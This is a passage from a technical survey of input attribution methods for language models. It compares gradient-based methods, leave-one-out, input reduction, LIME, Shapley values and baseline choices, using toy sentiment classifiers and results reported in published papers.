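| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

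GIM is much better than gradient × input, but its lead over AttnLRP is small. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset where both methods ran, GIM had the higher comprehensiveness in 17, AttnLRP in 9, and they tied in 4. GIM is hard to compare with IG on the smaller Qwen model, where IG scored 0.03 or less on five of the six datasets. Gradient × input did far better there, so a numerical problem may explain IG's low scores.

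Edin and colleagues also removed each change in turn, using five of the models. The figures below are averages of their results over all the models and datasets. Sufficiency measures how much support the prediction loses when only the top-ranked tokens remain, so lower is better.

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the higher temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
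| Without the fixed normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

For token attribution, most of the gain that Edin and colleagues report comes from handling normalisation and multiplication better. Both operations distort gradients whether or not the model is confident. The change that targets self-repair contributes little on average, even though they chose its temperature using two of the six test datasets. They nevertheless conclude that every change contributes meaningfully.

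### Adding curvature

If the slope at the input carries too little information, the way the slope changes might add some. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines this idea with two others, and explains the log-probability of a generated token:

score of token i = M_i × (0.5 × S_i + 0.5 × I_i)

M_i estimates how much information flows from token i to the prediction through the attention layers. S_i measures the curvature of the log-probability using the Hessian, the table of all its second derivatives with respect to the embeddings. I_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much masking token i changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens. None of the three can be negative, so HETA can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

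Curvature is useful at a peak. For F = 1 − (x − 1)², the slope at x = 1 is zero, but the second derivative of −2 correctly predicts that F will fall by 1 if x drops to 0. On a flat stretch, however, the second derivative is zero too. The ReLU network that the HETA paper uses to criticise IG outputs 0 whenever its two inputs add up to less than 2, so at (0, 0) the gradient and Hessian are both zero and give no sign of the rise further away. The paper's theoretical appendix describes curvature terms as "least needed" in flat directions, because the gradient's local error is small there.

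Curvature helps a little where a function levels off gradually. In the additive model, the gradient predicts that removing both words will lower p by 0.007. Adding the second derivative raises the estimate to 0.036, but p actually falls by 0.730. Both derivatives contain the factor p(1 − p), so both shrink as the model becomes more confident.

On flat stretches, HETA therefore depends on the masking term. This term is a form of leave-one-out, so both words in the either-word model score zero again.

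HETA's reported results are nevertheless far better than those of nine other methods. The paper tests four language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three datasets. Its main metric, Soft-NC, is how much the output probabilities shift when the input is perturbed according to the scores. For GPT-J on LongRA, a dataset of related word pairs separated by distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3, IG 1.87 and the best competitor 2.05. Curvature was not the main reason for the improvement, because when the paper varied the weights of the two terms, curvature without masking had the largest faithfulness error (0.254), compared with 0.179 for masking without curvature and 0.108 for equal weights.

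Other figures are hard to interpret. One test joins a story passage to a science passage that answers a question. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant science tokens minus the share on the story, so a method with no negative scores can't exceed 1. HETA's reported scores are between 4.25 and 5.10. The relevant tokens are those that two OpenAI models marked as necessary, so the test measures plausibility to other language models rather than faithfulness.

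The reported running time is also puzzling. Masking each token of a 2,048-token text separately takes about 2,000 runs of the model, yet the paper lists 1,230 seconds for 1,000 such texts, or 1.2 seconds each. Until other researchers reproduce these results, they are weak grounds for preferring HETA to simpler methods.

### What a modified backward pass gives up

The scores from DeepLIFT, LRP and GIM are not derivatives of the model's function, so they can't be checked the way an ordinary gradient can, by changing an embedding slightly and measuring the change in the output.

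DeepLIFT and LRP scores can also depend on how a network computes its output. Suppose "superb" counts double in the either-word model. One network computes the log-odds as −1 + 8·min(1, 2·x(superb) + x(moving)). Another caps the contribution of "superb" first and computes −1 + 8·min(1, min(1, 2·x(superb)) + x(moving)). The two networks give the same output for every review. With the empty review as the baseline, IG gives "superb" 5.33 and "moving" 2.67 in both. DeepLIFT and LRP give the same scores as IG on the first network, but on the second they give each word 4.

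Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a basic requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. IG meets this requirement, but Hao found that it produced visibly different heatmaps for three networks that classified strings identically and whose counters differed by less than 0.001 per step. The requirement did not apply because the networks' outputs were not exactly equal, but a user would hardly notice the difference between such networks.

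GIM also changes which effect is estimated. Edin and colleagues write that whether to estimate a joint or an individual effect depends on what the user wants to know, and that GIM assumes any change to the input affects all the interacting attention scores. In the either-word model, the effect of removing "superb" depends on whether "moving" stays, but a modified gradient gives only one number for both cases.

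## Removing words one at a time and in groups

Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing a word, while leave-one-out measures it by running the model without the word, so a near-zero gradient at the input doesn't affect its scores. But a word can still score zero if another word in the text provides the same evidence.

### Leave-one-out and the gradient

For a target score F and a text x, the leave-one-out score is

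score of word i = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Removing words one at a time from a text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the full text and one with each word removed. The software can delete the word, mask it or replace it, and the score depends on the choice.

If the replacement is an all-zero embedding, gradient × input is a straight-line estimate of this score. Let e be the word's embedding and g the gradient of F at that embedding. Moving the embedding from e to 0 gives

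F(x with e set to 0) ≈ F(x) + g · (0 − e)

Rearranging gives F(x) − F(x with e set to 0) ≈ g · e, which is gradient × input.

The approximation keeps only the first-derivative term and omits the higher-order terms, which can be larger. In the additive model, removing "superb" from "superb, moving film" lowers p by 0.0465. The first-derivative term accounts for 0.0036 of this drop, the second for 0.0073 and the third for 0.0097, which together make up less than half of it.

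*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) reports that the gradient picked the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. However, both were used to find the least important word, so their agreement doesn't show that the gradient accurately estimates the scores of important words.

### What a score of zero means

The table shows how far each target score falls when we remove words from "superb, moving film":

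| Words removed | Additive: log-odds | Additive: p | Either-word: log-odds | Either-word: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 4 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| "moving" | 4 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| "film" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" and "moving" | 8 | 0.730 | 8 | 0.730 |

A leave-one-out score of zero, like that of "superb" in the either-word model, means that removing only that word leaves the model's output unchanged, but the model may still use the word.

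The probability column of the additive model has a milder version of the same problem. The drops from removing each word alone add up to far less than the drop from removing both. The words therefore look nearly interchangeable when measured by probability, although each contributes separately to z.

Scores from single removals can also add up to more than the features' combined effect. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an example with two features, where the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so the scores add up to 2, although removing both lowers the output by only 1.

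Hao's counter network for subsequences such as "ab" provides a redundant input with a known answer, because the string "aacb" contains "ab" twice. Removing one "a" leaves the other before the "b", so the count of b's that follow an "a" stays the same. Both a's therefore score zero, and the "b" gets all the credit. Hao counts the a's as relevant and treats such zeros as errors, which is right if the user wants to know which letters form the pattern. But the zeros are correct if the user wants to know which single change would alter the output.

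People often give language models input that repeats itself. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) duplicates instructions in prompts, as templates and agent software often do, and finds that this exposes failures in methods that score each part by its own effect. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studies a procedure for building attribution benchmarks that masks each element of a page, keeps the element whose removal hurts the answer most and discards ambiguous cases. Out of 145 questions, the procedure kept 68% of those where the fact appeared once, but only 37% (11 of 30) of those where it had a copy. A benchmark built this way contains too few cases with repeated facts, so it probably makes leave-one-out look better than it is.

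Redundancy can also lead to a wrong conclusion about where an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) attributes an answer to knowledge from the model's training if no passage in the prompt has a positive leave-one-out score. But if two passages state the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer just as likely. The rule would then attribute the answer to training even though it came from the prompt.

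### Removing the least important word repeatedly

Leave-one-out also assumes that the model becomes less confident when it loses important information. Feng and colleagues tested this with input reduction. They removed the word with the lowest score, recomputed the scores and repeated this until one more removal would have changed the prediction. To find the shortest possible texts, they tried several removals at each step and kept up to five candidates.

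They applied input reduction to three tasks, each with its own model:

- SQuAD: answering a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. They shortened only the question.
- SNLI: deciding whether a sentence follows from another sentence, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They shortened only the sentence to be judged.
- VQA: answering a question about an image. They shortened only the question.

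The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words for SQuAD, 1.50 for SNLI and 2.30 for VQA. For example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

To test whether people could still do the tasks, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They showed the original texts to one group of crowd workers and the shortened texts to another. The last column of the table gives the results after they had retrained the models to be less confident on shortened texts. The figures are percentages, and those for SQuAD are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping answers.

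| Task | Original | Shortened | Shortened, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

People did much worse on most of the shortened texts, while the models' answers stayed the same. When the workers compared a shortened text with one of equal length made by removing random words, they chose the shortened one only 42% to 62% of the time. But the word "nonsense" fits some tasks better than others. With one or two words left, people still recognised 61% of the contradictions and did almost as well as before on neutral pairs. The models also still had the full paragraph, first sentence or image, so the SQuAD model had more to go on than the word "did".

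When the model was asked "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", its confidence values for the start and end of the answer were 0.90 and 0.89. Removing "Broncos", which the gradient ranked as the least important word, changed them only to 0.92 and 0.88, although a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about. Feng and colleagues argue that the low score for "Broncos" reveals a fault in the model, not in leave-one-out. This seems right, because the score correctly describes how little the model's confidence depends on the word. But a user who expects a sensible model might conclude from the score that the method is broken.

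Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data. When retraining the models, they rewarded them for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers to a shortened text. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed, while the average shortened SQuAD question grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words. This extra length may partly explain people's better results after retraining. Retraining on randomly shortened texts had no such effect.

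Some of the surviving words may be real cues in the data. When the researchers gave shortened SNLI examples to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. We would expect less agreement if the words mattered only because of quirks in one network. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) uses this idea by repeatedly masking words chosen by integrated gradients until the prediction changes, and searching the remaining words for shortcuts the model has learned.

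Input reduction can find redundant evidence that leave-one-out misses. In the either-word model, every word of "superb, moving film" scores zero at first. After "superb" is removed, removing "moving" would lower the log-odds by 8, so "moving" remains in the final text. The choice between the two words is arbitrary, and a user who sees only the final text wouldn't know that "superb" would have worked equally well. Keeping several candidates in parallel, as Feng and colleagues did, can reveal both one-word versions.

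Removing a word can change the importance scores of the remaining words, so a single heatmap can be misleading. In a question about who won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word after one removal and the least important after the next.

### Agreement with training examples

Wallace and colleagues kept leave-one-out but replaced confidence with a measure called conformity. They ran all the training examples through the network and stored each layer's output vectors. For a new text, they found the 75 training examples with the most similar vectors at each layer. Conformity is the share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class. A word's score is the drop in conformity when the word is removed.

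On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which average 20.23 words, leave-one-out highlighted an average of 5.79 words when it used confidence and 3.65 when it used conformity. A word counted as highlighted if its score divided by the sentence's total was at least 0.05. This division may explain part of the gap. When a model is nearly certain, all the drops in confidence can be tiny, and dividing them by their small total turns even trivial differences into highlights.

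Wallace and colleagues also tested how the methods treat "terribly" when it strengthens praise. In positive reviews, they replaced "great" with "terribly awesome", "terribly wonderful" or "terribly impressive". They ranked the words in the 66 resulting texts from most negative (rank 1) to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 with the gradient, 1.68 with confidence and 7.9 with conformity.

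The conformity scores match the meaning of the sentence better, but they may not describe the original classifier better. If "terribly" lowers the softmax probability of "positive", even before "awesome", a negative score is faithful to that classifier. Conformity scores come from a modified classifier that predicts from the neighbours' labels. On SNLI, it was almost as accurate as the original (81.0% against 81.2%), but two classifiers with similar accuracy can rely on different words, so someone who uses the softmax classifier needs an explanation of that classifier.

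A simpler remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the logits by a constant, chosen so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Wallace and colleagues found that this didn't improve the explanations. With two classes, it can't change the leave-one-out ranking, because it divides the log-odds of the full text and of every shortened text by the same constant.

Conformity doesn't solve the problem of redundancy either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes highlights no words, as when a review expresses praise in several ways, because the phrases left after removing a word keep the text close to the same neighbours. Conformity can also saturate, so that a word scores exactly zero if all the neighbours belong to the predicted class both with and without it.

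### Removing pairs

To detect redundancy, the user has to remove words together. For two words i and j, the interaction is

F(full text) − F(without i) − F(without j) + F(without both)

It is zero if the words contribute separately and negative if one can stand in for the other. It is positive if each needs the other, as in Naudot and colleagues' example, where it equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. These are the interactions of "superb" and "moving":

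| Target score | Additive model | Either-word model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 7 − 3 − 3 + (−1) = 0 | 7 − 7 − 7 + (−1) = −8 |
| Probability | −0.637 | −0.730 |

The log-odds separate the two models, whereas the probability makes both word pairs look redundant. A user who wants to know whether the network itself treats two words as substitutes should therefore compute interactions for the log-odds.

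The number of word pairs grows quickly with length, from 190 in a 20-word review to 499,500 in a 1,000-word document. Removing pairs may not be enough, since the prediction for a review with four interchangeable phrases changes only after all four are removed. A text of n words has 2^n subsets, more than a million for n = 20.

### Fitting a linear model

LIME runs the model on random variants of the text with some words missing, rather than on every subset of words. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present. The weights of the linear model are the word scores.

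For the toy classifiers, we can fit the linear model to all four combinations of "superb" and "moving". In the additive model, the fit to the log-odds is perfect and each word gets a weight of 4. In the either-word model, the best fit is

z ≈ 1 + 4·x(superb) + 4·x(moving)

The weights are again 4 each, so LIME gives weight to words that leave-one-out scores at zero. But the formula predicts log-odds of 1, 5, 5 and 9, while the true values are −1, 7, 7 and 7. The formula explains only two thirds of the variation (R² = 0.67, where 1 is a perfect fit). Reporting R² next to the scores therefore shows readers whether separate weights describe the model fairly.

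LIME fits the model near the original text, so it can give less weight to variants with many missing words. If each missing word halves a variant's weight, the scores in the either-word model fall from 4 to 2.67. They approach zero as the fit concentrates on texts with a single word missing. In the additive model, the scores stay at 4 whatever the weighting. LIME scores for redundant words therefore depend on a setting that users may never look at.

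Yin and colleagues found that BERT's confidence on film reviews fell more when they removed the words ranked highest by LIME than when they removed those ranked highest by single replacements (0.562 against 0.498).

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For text, the players are words and the payoff is the target score. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and noting how much each one raises the score when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Naudot and colleagues give the equivalent formula over subsets:

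value of word i = sum over subsets S without i of |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and the factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

"Film" contributes nothing in either toy classifier, so only the order of "superb" and "moving" matters. For the log-odds:

| Order | Additive: "superb" | Additive: "moving" | Either-word: "superb" | Either-word: "moving" |
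|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" first | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| "moving" first | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In both models, each word gets a Shapley value of 4, or 0.365 for the probability. Integrated gradients gave the same scores. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for the empty one, while leave-one-out scores may not.

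The average doesn't show how much a word's contribution depends on the other words. A contribution that is always 4 has the same average as one that is 8 half the time and 0 otherwise. Reporting each word's effect both when added to an empty text and when removed from the full text recovers some of this information. For "superb", these effects are 4 and 4 in the additive model but 8 and 0 in the either-word model. This takes about 2n runs instead of 2^n, although a one-word text is an unusual input for most models.

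Sharing credit also affects the ranking. If the either-word model accepted any of four praise words, each would have a Shapley value of 8/4 = 2 in a review that contained all four. A separate word that adds 3 points would outrank each of them, even though the four together add 8. Adding up the scores of words with similar meanings before ranking can therefore help.

Banzhaf values use a different average from Shapley values, weighting all subsets of the other words equally. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) covers both. With four interchangeable words, each one matters only when the other three are missing, which is true of one subset in eight. Each word then scores 1, and the scores add up to 4 instead of 8. An unweighted linear fit to all subsets gives the same scores as Banzhaf values, so a LIME user can see a similar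 shortfall.

Naudot and colleagues point out that when a language model chooses its words at random, two runs on the same subset can produce different texts. If the payoff depends on the text, the Shapley values may then no longer add up correctly. Storing the first result for each subset and reusing it makes them add up again, but each stored result is still one random draw. The problem doesn't arise if the target score is the probability of a fixed answer, because the model can compute that without generating any text.

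They also describe a method that takes less computation. It calculates Shapley values within a window of neighbouring words and leaves all the words outside the window in place. A window of one word gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the text gives the full Shapley values. In the either-word model with a window of two, "superb" scores 4. "Moving" scores 2, the average of 4 from the window it shares with "superb" and 0 from the window it shares with "film". The model treats "superb" and "moving" identically, but they get different scores because of their positions. If the two words are too far apart to share a window, both score zero.

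### Affordable versions for language models

In a prompt with several documents, the parts to remove are usually sentences or paragraphs, and the target score is often the log-probability of the model's whole response. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several ways of making leave-one-out cheaper:

- Reusing computation: in a model that reads from left to right, removing a sentence doesn't affect the internal values for earlier text. Storing them saves about half the calculations in theory and made the process 1.6 times as fast in practice.
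- Removing groups first: the software removes whole paragraphs, keeps those with the largest effects and then tests only the sentences inside them.
- Using a smaller model: a model from the same family scores the large model's response. For Llama with 70 billion parameters, the sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter version and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter version.

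Together, these measures can make the calculation more than 300 times as fast. Grouping works if the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

This high correlation doesn't rule out redundancy. If two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one may have little effect, and the software could discard both before it scores any sentences. Because AttriBoT is designed to reproduce the large model's leave-one-out scores, it also reproduces their misleading zeros.

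*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the leave-one-out scores with a number of model calls that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The method computes the gradient exactly and uses random directions to estimate the higher-order terms that gradient × input leaves out. For a maximum error of ε, the number of calls grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε. Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than twice as many calls, and each call takes more computation than an ordinary run.

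The guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink faster than any fixed percentage from one order to the next. Liaw and colleagues found terms that shrink in a way consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The choice of target score can matter. In the additive model, the log-odds have no higher-order terms, but the terms for p grow at first and eventually shrink by only about a quarter per order, so the guarantee doesn't apply to p. The error is also an absolute amount, so estimates with an error of 0.01 are useless if every removal lowers p by less than 0.001.

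Finding interactions takes more runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) starts like LIME, by running the model on random subsets of the input. It then fits a set of decision trees, which can represent combinations of words, instead of a linear model, and uses the trees to identify the most important interactions. This works because in language models, important larger groups tend to contain important smaller ones. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member of a strongest interaction were also among the strongest interactions.

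Butler and colleagues' method predicted the outputs for new subsets about 15% to 25% better than a linear model did. It also needed about a tenth as many runs as its predecessor SPEX, which takes about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. *SPEX* (2025) warns that its approach can fail unless a small number of interactions dominate. The newer method still needs many runs. In their experiments, Butler and colleagues used up to 8·n·log₂(n) runs for n features, which is 16,384 for a review of 256 words and 3,072 for a prompt with 64 sentences.

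Thies and colleagues also fit trees and extract Shapley or Banzhaf interactions from them. The trees only approximate the model, so the method can estimate the remaining error from the same runs and correct for it. This correction is reliable for the scores of single words, but for larger groups it can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, unless there are very many runs.

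A targeted search may be enough to explain a single confident prediction. Integrated gradients gives nonzero scores to both words in the either-word model, so it can supply a shortlist. Testing the ten highest-ranked words takes one run for the full text, ten for single removals and 45 for pairs, or 56 in total. If no pair changes the log-odds much, the user can remove all ten words at once. If the log-odds still stay high, the evidence is elsewhere in the text, or the model would give this answer to almost any text. If they fall, putting the words back one at a time shows which are enough to restore the prediction.

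## Choosing what stands for an absent word

The software must either delete a word or put something in its place, and integrated gradients (IG) needs a whole baseline input to start from. In the toy classifiers, an absent word contributes nothing, but real models rarely have a replacement that has no effect. When a prediction is confident, even a little evidence in the replacement can wipe out most of the scores.

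### The prediction at the baseline

Suppose a user explains "superb, moving film" with the additive model and replaces words with a padding token, the filler that software adds to short texts. The model has learned a weight of 2 for this token. If the user replaces both "superb" and "moving", z = −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, so the model still gives a 95% probability that the review is positive.

| | Replacement with weight 0 | Replacement with weight 2 |
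|---|---|---|
| p with both words replaced | 0.269 | 0.953 |
| Total for IG to divide, for p | 0.730 | 0.047 |
| Leave-one-out score of "superb", for p | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Leave-one-out score of "superb", for the log-odds | 4 | 2 |

The leave-one-out score for the log-odds only halves, whereas the score for p falls to an eighth of its value. In the less certain review "superb but slow film", replacing "superb" with the same padding token lowers p from 0.881 to 0.5. "Superb" then scores 0.381 instead of 0.762, so the score for p also halves. The score for p shrinks more in the confident review because the padding token keeps the model on the flat part of the probability curve.

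The padding token also gives "film" a nonzero score, even though the model ignores the word. Replacing "film" with it raises the log-odds from 7 to 9, so "film" scores −2. Every word's score has fallen by 2, so the order of the words is still right. But a tool that ranks words by absolute value would place "film" level with "superb" and "moving".

It therefore helps to run the model on the baseline before reading any scores. Sinha Roy and Kundu repeat the original advice for IG that the model's output on the baseline should be near zero. The meaning of a near-zero output depends on the target score. With two classes, log-odds of 0 mean that the model is undecided, but a probability near 0 means that it confidently predicts the other class. An undecided language model with 50,000 possible next tokens gives every token a probability near 0. If the model still makes the original prediction with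 high confidence on the baseline, the scores can explain only the small remaining rise in confidence.

### What each replacement measures

| In place of the word | What the score measures | Where the model met it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | The effect of shortening the text | In short texts, but rarely in sentences with a gap |
| Zero vector | The effect of an embedding without content | Usually nowhere |
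| Padding token | The effect of filler | At the ends of short texts, usually hidden from the other tokens |
| Mask token | The effect of an unknown word | In models that learned to fill in masked words |
| End-of-text token | The effect of a break between documents | Between documents |
| Average embedding | The effect of a blend of the whole vocabulary | Nowhere |
| Words from a language model | What the word adds to its context | In ordinary text |
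| Many real texts | How this text differs from typical ones | In ordinary text, but not in the blends between two texts |

Deletion is easy to understand, but it can create a new meaning. Without "dull", "not a dull film" becomes "not a film". Deletion also moves every later word one position forward. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes an attention mask that keeps the other words in their positions. It stops the model from attending to the removed word and rescales the remaining attention weights to sum to 1. However, few models have been trained on sentences with a gap in the middle. IG can't use deletion because a deleted word has no embedding from which to start the path.

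Enguehard argues that a zero vector, which seems like the text equivalent of a black image, isn't guaranteed to represent an absent word, since the embedding of a meaningful word could lie close to zero. In BERT, the vector is no longer zero when it reaches the first layer, because adding position information and normalising the result turns it into a vector of normal size.

Users can't assume that the padding token is neutral either, although researchers disagree about why. Enguehard thinks that training leaves its embedding untouched, so it could lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu suspect that training changes the embedding.

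A model that generates text from left to right learns that the text after an end-of-text token may be unrelated to the text before it. Replacing a word in the middle of a prompt with this token could therefore weaken the influence of all the earlier words as well as removing that word.

Using the average embedding avoids choosing a particular token, but the average weights rare and common tokens equally and may not resemble any word. Edin and colleagues' GIM instead uses the embedding of a whitespace token, which at least appears in the model's training text.

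For BERT and similar models, the mask token is the best candidate to represent missing information. Enguehard argues that because the token replaced random words in training, its embedding should ideally be equally close to every word. But a mask marks a hidden word for the model to predict, not an empty position, and the model may predict that word correctly.

The number of masks matters too. BERT's original training masked only about 12% of the tokens, so a sentence with one mask resembles the training data, but an IG baseline made up entirely of masks does not. The later training that turns BERT into a classifier usually contains no masks, although some researchers add them so they can use masking as a test.

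Expected gradients averages IG over many real texts used as baselines, which reduces the dependence on any one baseline. The scores then add up to the model's output minus its average output for those texts. If the model gives half of the reference reviews p = 0.999 and the other half p = 0.001, the word scores for a confident positive review add up to about 0.5. However, each word's score depends on which words happen to be in the same position in the reference reviews.

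*XU-RS* (2026) uses this method to explain how wide a range of probabilities a language model allows for its answer. For Llama, it averages the scores from three collections of 1,024 reference prompts each. It then tests the highest-ranked token by setting its embedding to zero and comparing the effect with the average for 20 random draws from the question and answer options. This kind of replacement differs from the one used to compute the scores, so a token that passes the test is less likely to have ranked first because of the choice of baseline.

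### Comparisons on BERT-type models

Sinha Roy and Kundu ran a model on inputs of different lengths, made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens, and recorded the output:

| Input made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding tokens | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

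The paper doesn't specify the model or the unit of its outputs. The numbers can't be probabilities, because some are above 1. If they are log-odds, 100 mask tokens give a probability of 0.52, close to undecided, and 100 padding tokens give 0.75. A single mask token would give 0.80, so the mask is not neutral for very short texts. If the numbers are raw logits, we can't tell how undecided the model was without the other class's logit.

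In Enguehard's removal tests, ordinary IG did much better with the mask token than with padding. Sequential IG, which replaces one word at a time, did about equally well with either. This is probably because a single odd token does little harm in an otherwise intact sentence, whereas a baseline full of odd tokens can be unlike anything the model saw in training.

The mask token did worse in a comparison by Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They explained BERTAgent, a model based on RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the capacity to set goals and pursue them. They tried four IG baselines with 300 steps on samples of tweets, film reviews and personal stories:

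| Baseline | Finding the influential words | Output at the baseline | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Among the best | Lowest at most lengths | Slightly above the mask token |
| Mask | Worst | Fairly constant, always above zero vectors | Lowest |
| Padding | Among the best | High for long texts | Among the highest |
| Average embedding | Among the best | Highest for long texts | Among the highest |

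The differences in finding influential words were small, but the mask token's disadvantage was consistent and statistically significant. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector. An output near zero is a sensible goal for BERTAgent because its scale runs from negative to positive agency.

Numerical error should count for little in this choice, because a path can be easy to integrate and still start from an unhelpful baseline.

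Both papers found that the output for padding was well above zero in long texts. Their findings on the mask token conflict, and their experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Aghababaei and colleagues studied agency rather than sentiment and ranked words by absolute value. As the "film" example showed, that ranking can promote irrelevant words if the replacement itself carries evidence. The way a test removes words could also matter, because a baseline has an advantage in any test that uses the same replacement. Until someone varies these factors separately, the mask token is only a reasonable starting point for BERT-type models.

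Sequential IG's advantage over ordinary IG also shrank in this comparison. With a zero baseline, sequential IG was better only at finding the words whose removal changed the output, and only in texts of up to about ten tokens.

### Models without a mask token

Most models that generate text from left to right never learned a mask token, so researchers need a substitute. Enguehard recommends padding for such models, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or a zero vector. But many of these models lack a dedicated padding token, and software often uses another token instead.

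*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) lists the tokens it uses to mask words. Llama-3-8B gets a reserved token with no assigned purpose, while OLMo 2 and many Qwen models get the end-of-text token. Within Qwen3, the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions get the end-of-text token, but the 8-billion and 14-billion versions get a placeholder for image input. If two models with different replacement tokens responded differently to a missing word, the tokens could be the reason.

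Another solution is to train the model with masks from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* does this with Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that generates text block by block, and uses the mask embedding as the IG baseline. Each block of training text had its own masking rate, chosen at random between 0% and 100%, so the model, unlike BERT, was trained on some blocks with almost every token masked. The paper argues that removing a token is a valid test only if training included inputs with tokens removed, and that neither zero vectors nor padding meets this condition in ordinary left-to-right models.

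This is a good argument for the mask as an endpoint, but the paper provides little evidence that the token scores are better. It measures the interpretability of the model's internal concepts rather than its input attributions. The scores also explain the raw logit, which can rise without making the chosen token more likely. The method can't be used to explain an existing model, because the masks have to be part of the model's training.

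Even with a trained mask, the user must decide which tokens to mask. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* masks the whole prompt but keeps the tokens that the model has already generated. Its scores therefore measure what the prompt still contributes at that point in generation. If the generated text already reveals the answer, the prompt's scores may be small even though the answer came from the prompt.

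### Filling the gap with likely words

The software can fill the gap with ordinary words instead of a special token. Input marginalisation uses a masked language model such as BERT to find words that would fit, runs the classifier with each of them and averages the results, giving likelier words more weight. The classifier therefore receives fluent text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* reports that even a version using a limited number of samples was more than ten times slower than the other ways of removing words in the study.

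*Double Trouble* (2021), a critique of input marginalisation, tested a faster version of the method that uses only the ten most likely replacement words. On film reviews, this version did about as well as the full one in a deletion test, with scores of 0.473 and 0.478, where lower is better. But the word scores from the two versions had an average correlation of only 0.72. Similar average test scores can therefore hide quite large differences between individual explanations.

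#### Using the model's own probabilities

A separate language model introduces its own expectations into the explanation. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this by using the probabilities of the model that they want to explain. They score a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response with and without knowledge of that token:

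score = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with the token unknown)]

To get the second probability, they try every token w in the vocabulary:

P(response | token unknown) = sum over w of B(w) × P(response | prompt with w in the gap)

B(w) is the probability that w belongs in the gap, given the rest of the prompt. A left-to-right model can't provide this directly, because it predicts each token only from earlier ones. Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to bring in the later tokens:

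B(w) is proportional to P(w | earlier tokens) × P(later prompt tokens | earlier tokens and w)

For example, suppose only three words could fill the place of "superb" in a review, and the response is "positive". The table gives the weights B(w) for two versions of the review. For simplicity, the probability of the response depends only on the word in the gap.

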